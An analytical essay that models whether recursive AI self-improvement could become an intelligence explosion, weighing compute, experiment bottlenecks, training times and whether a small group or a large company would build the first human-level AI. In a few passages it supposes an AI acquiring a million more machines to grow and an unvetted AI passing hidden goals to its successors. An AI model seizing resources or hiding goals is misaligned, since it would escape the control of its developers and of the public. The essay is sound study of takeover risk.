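C appears in the equation only as a multiplier, C^λ. When λ is 0.5, a million times as much compute makes research a thousand times as fast, but it doesn't change r, which determines whether improvement accelerates. If r is below 1, an AI's growth rate falls as it improves, whether it runs on a million machines or a desktop. The AI with more machines gets through the same stages sooner.

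This conflicts with Yudkowsky's comparison between an AI and a pile of uranium, because in Ord's equation more compute cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the first human-made chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Adding uranium bricks raised k, because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. More uranium could therefore turn a fizzle into an explosion.

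The pile could still be the better guide if r changes as an AI grows. More compute might let an AI do kinds of research that it couldn't do before, which might raise the returns to its work. Ord warns against relying on a fixed power of A. When he replaces A^r with A × log(A), growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He also shows that no measurement over a limited range can prove that an explosion is coming or rule one out. In the July interview he thought that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an explosion, though he found one credible. Progress might flatten out as the work got more complex.

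The Chicago pile also shows why timing matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out some time after the atoms split. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Each round takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI used every new idea immediately. In practice, someone has to build the next AI before it can contribute anything. Ord calls the time from one AI to the next the generation time.

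If every round takes at least some minimum time, efficiency can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. An AI whose gain in each round is proportional to the square of its ability would reach infinite ability in a finite time if improvement were continuous. With rounds of fixed length, its growth is instead doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

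A true blow-up requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. If AIs were doubling computer speeds, each doubling would let them do the next one in half the time. The first might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. The gains don't have to grow from round to round, as long as they add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten too slowly, because their total length has no limit.

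Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that real rounds could get arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, improving how developers train a model takes months, and changing the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly. He expects growth to accelerate while AIs take over the work and shorten the rounds, then to settle at a higher but steady percentage rate, and finally to level off.

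Even without acceleration, the result could be dangerous. Ord gives the example of automation simply making progress ten times faster. The large AI's million-fold gain would then take about 15 months instead of 12.6 years.

While C stays fixed, both AIs pass through the same levels of effective labour under the equation, and the large AI reaches each one 63 times sooner. This comparison holds even if neither AI reaches infinity. A minimum round length would reduce the ratio. If both AIs needed ten rounds to reach some level and each round took at least three months, both would need at least two and a half years, however much compute they had.

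### Would more computers shorten a round?

The final training run is only the last step of a round. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies first run experiments at various sizes, generate training data, test which ideas work, and train models they never release. Forethought's March 2025 note on retraining put the final run at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years.

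A developer can shorten a training run by giving up some of the gain from better methods. If training becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time. In Forethought's central case, efficiency then has to double six times instead of five before progress becomes twice as fast. The note's author expected this to make acceleration take about 20% longer, assuming that developers had been shortening their training runs all along.

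Training runs would cause much more delay if they were still long when AI took over the research. In one of the note's simple models, software goes to infinity in five months if every improvement takes effect at once. If the AI needs continual retraining, it takes 16 months when the first run lasts 100 days and ten months when it lasts 30. The note describes this model as rough, but it suggests that an organisation with enough spare chips to cut its first run from 100 days to 30 could save about six months.

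But the AIs in Goetz's comparison have no spare chips. Training on D tokens takes as much computation as producing 3D tokens with the finished model. If an AI uses all of its machines to think at ten tokens per second, training it on 10 trillion tokens with those machines would take about 95,000 years. The figure is the same for the desktop and the million servers because model size cancels out. Neither AI could retrain itself in the modern way on the hardware it runs on. It would need either a method that learns from far less text or improvements that require little or no retraining, such as lower-precision arithmetic or better software around the model.

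This makes the break-even figure of 4,000 machines look too low. With that many, the small AI would still need about 24 years for one such training run, and finishing in 100 days would take about 350,000 machines. For improvements that depend on full retraining, the small AI would have to grow nearly as much as Goetz imagined before it gained much from its efficient design. The large AI, as he described it, would be even worse off, because it would need 350,000 times its million servers. A present-day company would not have this problem, since it already has the machines that trained its model.

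Adding chips also stops helping at some point. A model learns in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives the shortest possible training time as

4 × n × τ × (D ÷ b)

where n is the number of layers in the model, τ is the minimum delay for each of four stages per layer, and b is the number of tokens in each step. With 100 layers, a delay of ten millionths of a second, 10 trillion tokens of text and 10 million tokens per step, the minimum is a little over an hour. Chips would spend most of their time waiting for data long before a run got that short. Developers can reduce the number of steps by putting more text into each one, and how far they can take this largely decides whether the delay ever matters in practice.

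So far, developers with more compute have mostly used it to build bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI has studied how long training runs can keep getting longer while hardware and software improve. If a run has to use the methods known when it starts, one that starts T years before a deadline gets T years of work out of its chips. But if methods become three times as efficient each year, the run's methods are 3^T times less efficient than those available at the deadline. Its effective output is therefore proportional to T ÷ 3^T, which is largest when T is about 11 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the best length is about five months. The best length doesn't depend on the number of chips, so faster progress would shorten it equally for large and small projects.

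The two projects might differ more in how long they spend checking each new model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists the rising cost of validation as one possible limit on long-term growth, and notes that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker. A company with customers and lawyers may test a new model for weeks before letting it help build its successor. A few programmers could skip the tests and start the next round the same day. They would also be more likely to miss a model with goals of its own, and Ord warns that such a model could pass those goals on to every later AI.

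## Does AI research need experiments that only a large organisation can run?

In Ord's growth equation, all of an AI's compute goes into thinking. In practice, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Testing a new training method requires training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two, and many promising ideas fail. A laboratory's chips therefore have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. If AI provided a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

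The price of an experiment depends mainly on its size. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly $700 million at $2 an hour per H100. A test run a thousandth as large costs $700,000. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and training, it could do six full-size runs at once, or 6,000 at a thousandth of the size. A single H100 would take 40 years to finish one of these smaller runs.

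### Can more thinking replace testing?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a company short of one can largely replace it with the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one without the other helps little, just as a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred bakers.

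A common formula combines experiment compute K and researchers L into research effort F. With equal weights, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with K and L both equal to 1, and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while the compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
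|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 (almost none) | 1.08 | 1.08 |

When σ is 2, ρ is ½ and F is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. When σ is 0.1, ρ is −9. Since 100⁻⁹ is practically zero, the extra researchers raise F by only 8%.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into a growth equation much like Ord's. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as Ord's, and the earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, still has an r of 1.2. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, only half of λ counts, so r falls to 0.95 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit the rate of progress, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu think that condition is fairly implausible, because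 a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

All of this assumes a fixed supply of compute. If K and L both grow a thousandfold, so does F, whatever the value of σ. A small AI that gets a thousand machines can therefore have more researchers and more experiments, so a low σ doesn't hold it back. The large AI can free some machines for experiments by becoming more efficient, but after that it can acquire few more. A severe shortage of compute for experiments would therefore support Goetz's claim that the AI with more headroom has the easier path.

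### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the rental price of the graphics cards each company was probably using at the time.

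In the first version of the analysis, K is the compute a company uses for research. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. In the second version, K is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's leading models, which is the number of experiments of roughly that size the company could run. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

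| Observations or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions disagree because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more calculations per employee as the price fell, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

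Whitfill and Wu say their checks give similar results, but one of them considerably weakens the optimistic estimate. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

The pessimistic estimate has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and the estimate depends on changes in headcounts, wages and prices. The ratio may also be wrong, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute. Neither estimate is good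 enough to settle the question.

### Making experiments go further

Forethought expects compute to be less of an obstacle than the pessimistic estimate implies. Experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can train ten times as many models of a given ability. AI researchers could also plan their experiments more carefully, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones.

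Sceptics answer that when training becomes ten times as efficient, the company's next leading model uses the better method too, so an experiment close to the frontier needs as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu count experiments in this way. Which count is right depends on the AI's goal. If it is trying to do the same work on fewer machines, each gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed for the next test. But if it is trying to become much more capable, it needs to know what will work in models larger than any it has trained.

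The argument about small experiments depends on how well their results extrapolate to large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but point out that if it stays constant, it doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. An explosion would be more likely if AIs became steadily better than people at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

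Experiments are only one of several possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training the resulting models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI can replace human thinking in research. Its model leaves out compute for experiments and for training, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an intelligence explosion.

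### Gains that appear mainly in large models

A small experiment is useful only if its result still holds in a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines this for well-known improvements to language models made between 2012 and 2023. The researchers started with a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way the model keeps track of word order or the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. They then measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than half.

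The improvements also overlapped. The individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but measurements showed that a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

The researchers then trained models of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A modern transformer's advantage over an early one was roughly the same at every size, but its advantage over an LSTM grew with size. The modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If that trend continued up to the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

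The study combines this with two other gains at the same compute budget. Training smaller models on more text cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements together cut it by a factor of 2.6. The three gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally, the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and text account for 88% of the total. In very small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only twentyfold. By comparison, Moore's law alone would have improved chips by a factor of 32 in ten years.

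The 88% is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and leading models have many thousands of times more. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers is 25% too large or too small. But the experiments didn't cover better training data or mixture-of-experts models, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The study is good evidence that the size of a gain can depend on the size of the model, but weaker evidence about how much of recent progress came from gains of this kind.

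If gains do depend on size, efficiency varies with the amount of compute, so it can't be treated as a single multiplier as it is in L = C × A. The same published idea may be worth far more to a company with a huge training budget than to a few programmers. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture of experts models of growing size appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays at twofold.

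### What small experiments can miss

A small project would probably not have missed the transformer. A saving of nearly eightfold is hard to overlook, and the researchers discovered that it grew with size using models that a single modern card can easily train. An H100 does 10¹⁶ operations in about 25 seconds and about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, which is roughly a quarter of the 2023 budget used in the study. A few programmers with one card can therefore run much larger experiments than those that revealed the trend.

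Small organisations would have had more trouble finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing training budget between the two, but it gave too much to model size. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the test models. The rule gives similar results to the better one in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and the two diverge noticeably only in larger runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published the correction in 2022. Even a well-equipped laboratory had drawn the wrong conclusion from small tests, though at 2023 budgets the mistake raised the compute needed by less than a factor of four.

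An idea that makes small models worse but large ones better would be even harder to find. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises this possibility but gives no example. A project that could only test small models would discard such an idea, while a large company could retest some of its failed ideas on larger models.

Goetz's programmers are better placed than a small project using ordinary methods. Their AI already has human ability on one machine, so they need to know what works at that size, not in a model that fills a data centre. But either AI would need about 95,000 years to retrain itself on its own hardware, so even a test a thousandth as long would take about 95 years. Neither could test many training methods of the usual kind without more machines, and the small AI has far more machines left to obtain.

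### How much AI research does AI already do?

Google's AlphaEvolve, a language-model agent that searches for better algorithms, is an early example of an AI making AI development cheaper. According to Whitfill and Wu, its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. A 1% saving is worth $7 million on a $700 million training run, but about $48 to a project that rents one H100 for 100 days. The 1% figure doesn't account for the cost of the search or how much people contributed. An AI would need about 1,375 successive savings of 1% to reduce its need for compute a millionfold.

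Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 covers a much wider range of work. IT之家 reports that the company sorted its sample of tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. The automation scale, which comes from Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no people involved), and "led" means AL4. Epoch AI had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and scored how far current AI could automate each one.

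The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to grade Anthropic's own work. It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. A reader made a similar point about programming in a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models. If half of a researcher's time goes on other work that nothing can replace, even instant programming can at most double the amount of useful code.

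Estimates vary widely on how much faster AI would improve if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim by Anthropic that implies researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The post's own guess is that five times would be enough, and its understanding is that a model by the AI Futures Project would put the figure at around eight. If the relationship were a simple power law, researchers working 100 times as fast would speed up progress about 7-fold using the figure of five, 5-fold using eight, and 2.4-fold using 40. All three results suggest that experiments and other bottlenecks absorb most of the benefit of faster researchers.

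METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for the effect on progress itself. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, staff and training compute. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

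Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without the other causes progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as before.

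*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. This counts somewhat against the most pessimistic estimate of σ. But METR didn't observe a company whose AI researchers multiplied while its compute stayed fixed. Anthropic's compute was growing very quickly over the same period, so the finding can't show what would happen to an AI that couldn't get more machines.

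Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would probably be the best evidence on whether a large company's AI research is limited by a shortage of experiments.

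The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, defined as the time human testers needed for them. In METR's original results, that length had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

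Models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, and it is hard to train a model to do this because success can take a long time to confirm.

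This weakness matters for the dispute over σ, because researchers can make up for having fewer experiments only if they choose well which ones to run. A million copies of an AI that write excellent code but choose experiments badly would use up a laboratory's chip time without learning much. A large company can tolerate many wasted runs and has experienced people to reject the worst proposals before anyone runs them, while a few programmers with one graphics card would have to choose well almost every time.

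## Could a small group build the first such AI at all?

Goetz compared what a small AI and a large one could do once they existed. How much this matters depends on how likely the small one is to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that a first AI on a desktop would have a 50% chance of setting off an intelligence explosion within weeks, and that a first AI filling a company's data centres would have a 10% chance. If p is the probability that the small one comes first, the overall chance of such a fast explosion is

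0.5p + 0.1(1 − p)

The chance is 10.4% with p at 1%, almost the same as if small projects didn't exist, and 22% with p at 30%. Goetz thought p was low and that this made an intelligence explosion less likely. People who accept the rest of his argument but doubt that a few programmers could build the first AI therefore have a reason to expect a slower explosion.

### The price of being first

In *I know when the Singularity will occur*, Goetz asked readers to estimate how much money people would spend on building the first AI of average human ability. He expected a large sum, because similarly ambitious firsts, such as the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome, had taken heavy spending. He wrote that a very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and sequenced the genome alone, but nobody did.

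The genome is a better comparison than the moon landing, which required an enormous rocket whatever the method, but it supports Goetz's argument less well than he suggests. The public project cost about $3 billion. In 1998 a private company, Celera, started a competing project with a faster method and about $300 million. Celera also used the public project's published data, and the two announced their drafts together in 2000. Celera's method made up for much of the difference in funding, but its budget was still far more than a few programmers could afford.

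Goetz also thought it very possible that spending on the first AI follows a power law, so that large corporations deserve more weight than lone hackers, "no matter how many of those hackers there are". In a power law, each tenfold increase in spending makes an outcome rarer by the same factor. This doesn't by itself favour large corporations. For example, if the first AI costs at least $10,000, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is proportional to 1/√x, the chance that it costs more than a billion dollars is only about 0.3%.

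Goetz's argument depends on a project's chance of success rising quickly with its budget. Suppose there are ten companies with $10 billion each and 10,000 small groups with $100,000 each. If a project's chance is proportional to its budget, the companies together are 100 times as likely to succeed as the small groups. If it is proportional to the square root of the budget, the small groups together are about three times as likely to succeed as the companies. The number of small groups matters too. Even if chance is proportional to budget, a million of them would together have as good a chance as the ten companies.

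The number of hackers matters unless building such an AI costs more than any of them can pay. The commenter who called the algorithm the hard part of AI was in effect denying that it costs that much. He also pointed out that Google hadn't existed thirty years earlier and didn't do most of the world's AI research. He thought Google's data was hardly an advantage, because an AI might be just as clever after learning from very little. That is a poor description of today's language models, which learn from trillions of words, but it could still be true of some other kind of AI.

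### Einstein and the atomic bomb

Later in 2013, the LessWrong post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* used the history of science to reach a conclusion close to Goetz's. It responded to Yudkowsky, who seemed to believe that an organisation as small as his own, MIRI, could build human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had compared the problem to building a star, which people know is hard because somebody would have to gather a vast amount of hydrogen. He argued that building a mind feels just as hard because nobody knows how to do it, but that it might turn out to be easy once it is no longer confusing. He thought the work needed a few very bright researchers free to follow their ideas, and that governments were bad at providing this freedom.

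The post replied that people give individuals too much credit for scientific progress. Some think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, although the Manhattan Project involved more than 100,000 people. Nobel committees increasingly split prizes among several winners, and single-author scientific papers have almost disappeared.

These facts describe typical research, and an individual might still have the one idea that matters. Einstein was the sole author of the paper that related mass to energy. A small group has a reasonable chance if building such an AI is like finding that equation, but almost none if it is like building the atomic bomb.

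Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, expected building the first such AI to be more like building the atomic bomb. In the comments on the post, he wrote that the easiest path was probably to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem" and let the resulting "Kludge AI" stumble into recursive self-improvement. He reasoned that evolution had produced general intelligence without any philosophical insight, so a company or a government might too. He doubted that Google would succeed with the computers of 2013, but thought such an attempt could well work with those of 35 years later. He hoped that rare philosophical skill would get small groups there sooner. The companies that lead AI in 2026 have followed a path much closer to the one he thought easiest.

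The post quotes a better argument for small groups from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet Yudkowsky thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If extra researchers add so little, a large company gains little from having thousands of them. According to the post, it is true that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time needed, but much of the slowdown probably came from problems getting harder.

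In Ord's growth equation, Yudkowsky's explanation corresponds to a low λ and the post's explanation to a high β. Only a low λ helps the small group, because a high β means that problems get harder for everyone. With λ at 0.5, a company with 2,500 researchers works about 22 times as fast as a group of five, instead of 500 times. That is still a large advantage, and it doesn't include the company's chips.

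### Outpacing everyone else

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two argued about small projects from November 2008 onward. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

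The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Within a few years he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Its tools had not made it extraordinarily productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

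Hanson later turned this into a general objection. The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software, so a small project could take over the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps everyone else too. A project that shares nothing stops others from copying it, but also gives up income that would help it grow. Hanson compared imagining a lone superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it by himself.

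Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team lacked "recursivity", his word for how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He also expected an AI's improvements to stay with the AI that made them. AI programs in 2008 were designed so differently that none could use what another had learnt. It would be much easier for an AI to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI with different code. By the time AIs could translate one another's improvements, they would be able to do AI theory themselves, and the intelligence explosion would already have started.

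Yudkowsky was describing the AI of his day and left it to his opponents to show that it would change, which it has, a great deal. Nearly all leading language models now use the transformer, so an improvement to one often works in another. DeepSeek also distilled much of R1's ability into Alibaba's Qwen models. Hanson had listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep a winner from getting far ahead, and both are now common in AI.

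Hanson was less accurate about the value of big ideas. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference. The switch from LSTMs to transformers did, and may have made the largest training runs of 2023 several hundred times more efficient. But the transformer was introduced by researchers at Google, who published it.

Goetz's argument answers part of Hanson's objection. An AI that can take over a million more machines doesn't need to out-innovate anybody at first, because it can grow by acquiring resources. But the objection then applies to its builders. If a few programmers have an AI that runs on one desktop, when a giant company's needs a million, they have already out-innovated the rest of the world by a factor of a million.

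### A brain in a box in a basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest recent explanation of how a few people could build the first such AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, does not expect language models to become able to found and run a large company without human help, however large developers make them. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that somebody will eventually discover.

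His evidence for this core is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all use roughly the same learning algorithm, whether they are learning to see or to run a business. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and evolution changed it little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works.

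Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card could run an AI of this kind that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and could even train it. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks once researchers have learnt to speed it up. An H100 running at full speed for two weeks would perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, some 400,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training run used. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once they knew how.

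Learning as efficient as Byrnes imagines would fill a gap in Goetz's story. A desktop AI that learnt as language models do would take about 95,000 years to retrain itself on its own machine. One that learnt as efficiently as Byrnes imagines would take weeks, so it could run its own experiments before it got any more hardware.

Byrnes also expects a very sudden rise. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything clearly relevant to general intelligence, only about 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, by which he means AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects this to take two years or less. The AI 2027 scenario involves millions of person-years of research over the same stretch.

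Byrnes expects so little work because of how the AI would learn. A language model quickly becomes useful by imitating what people have written, but it is unclear how imitation could take it far beyond human knowledge. An AI that learns like a brain has to build up its understanding for itself. Byrnes compares it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learnt board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far past that level took very little more. None of this requires the AI to improve itself. It might do so near the end, but Byrnes thinks that would only shorten an already short rise in ability.

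The objection that builders take the easy gains early, which would make progress smooth, applies here too. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if something slow held it back, and he can't think what that would be. He says researchers who got stuck could look for tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. This is a fair challenge, but his failure to think of an obstacle is not strong evidence that there isn't one. AlphaZero is also an awkward precedent for a basement project, because DeepMind belonged to Google and used thousands of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games.

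### Why has nobody found it?

Companies spend huge sums on AI, so if a simple and far cheaper method existed, one would expect them to have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof since 1859 despite a $1 million prize, so a problem can evidently go unsolved for a very long time even when the reward is large.

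Byrnes expected language models to be no more than helpful tools in the search for a new kind of AI, like search engines and software libraries. He seems to have underestimated them, since Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research by August 2026. If a language model finds the brain's algorithm, the company that owns the model will probably know first, and it will have about a million chips to run the new AI on.

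A small group would also have trouble keeping its lead over a company that was reading its work. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new kind of AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Large companies can read these results too. To do 30 person-years of work in two years, a group needs fifteen people, and a company that noticed the first promising result could assign hundreds. The small group would probably have to do the last and most important part in secret.

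The probability that Byrnes's story comes true is the product of several others. For example, a 20% chance that a new kind of AI arrives before language models can do AI research unaided, a 50% chance that it can be trained on one card, and a 30% chance that a small group then finishes it first give 3%. Byrnes's essay implies much higher figures for the first two. If each were 80% and the third stayed at 30%, the product would be about 19%. Most of the disagreement is about the first figure, and evidence on how far language models can go is arriving quickly.

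### What the leaders spend

For language models, the record since 2013 strongly supports Goetz. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's costs about $700 million at rental prices, and Bogaart and colleagues found that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026.

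Anthropic was a small group in 2021, when a few former OpenAI employees founded it. Goetz was wrong when he wrote that anyone who received a billion dollars in 2013 would still be fifteen years and $299 billion behind Google. But Anthropic caught up by raising a lot of money and renting a lot of chips. A small group with a promising method can usually find investors, so it may no longer be small by the time it builds a human-level AI. This supports Goetz's main claim about size, even though he was wrong about who would win.

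The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that got close to the leaders for much less money. It reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of research and earlier experiments. A few programmers with one such GPU would have needed more than 300 years for the same run.

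### How far behind are the followers?

DeepSeek-V3 was also well behind the best models of its time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open-weight model that outscored all earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with the first closed model to reach the same score. DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier, the longest lag on record. By mid-2026 the lag had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

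Other methods give different estimates. Using its own index, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for early 2026, up from three months in October 2025. The four-month lag was about the same difference in ability as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lags are longer for some skills. In a test of whether models understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

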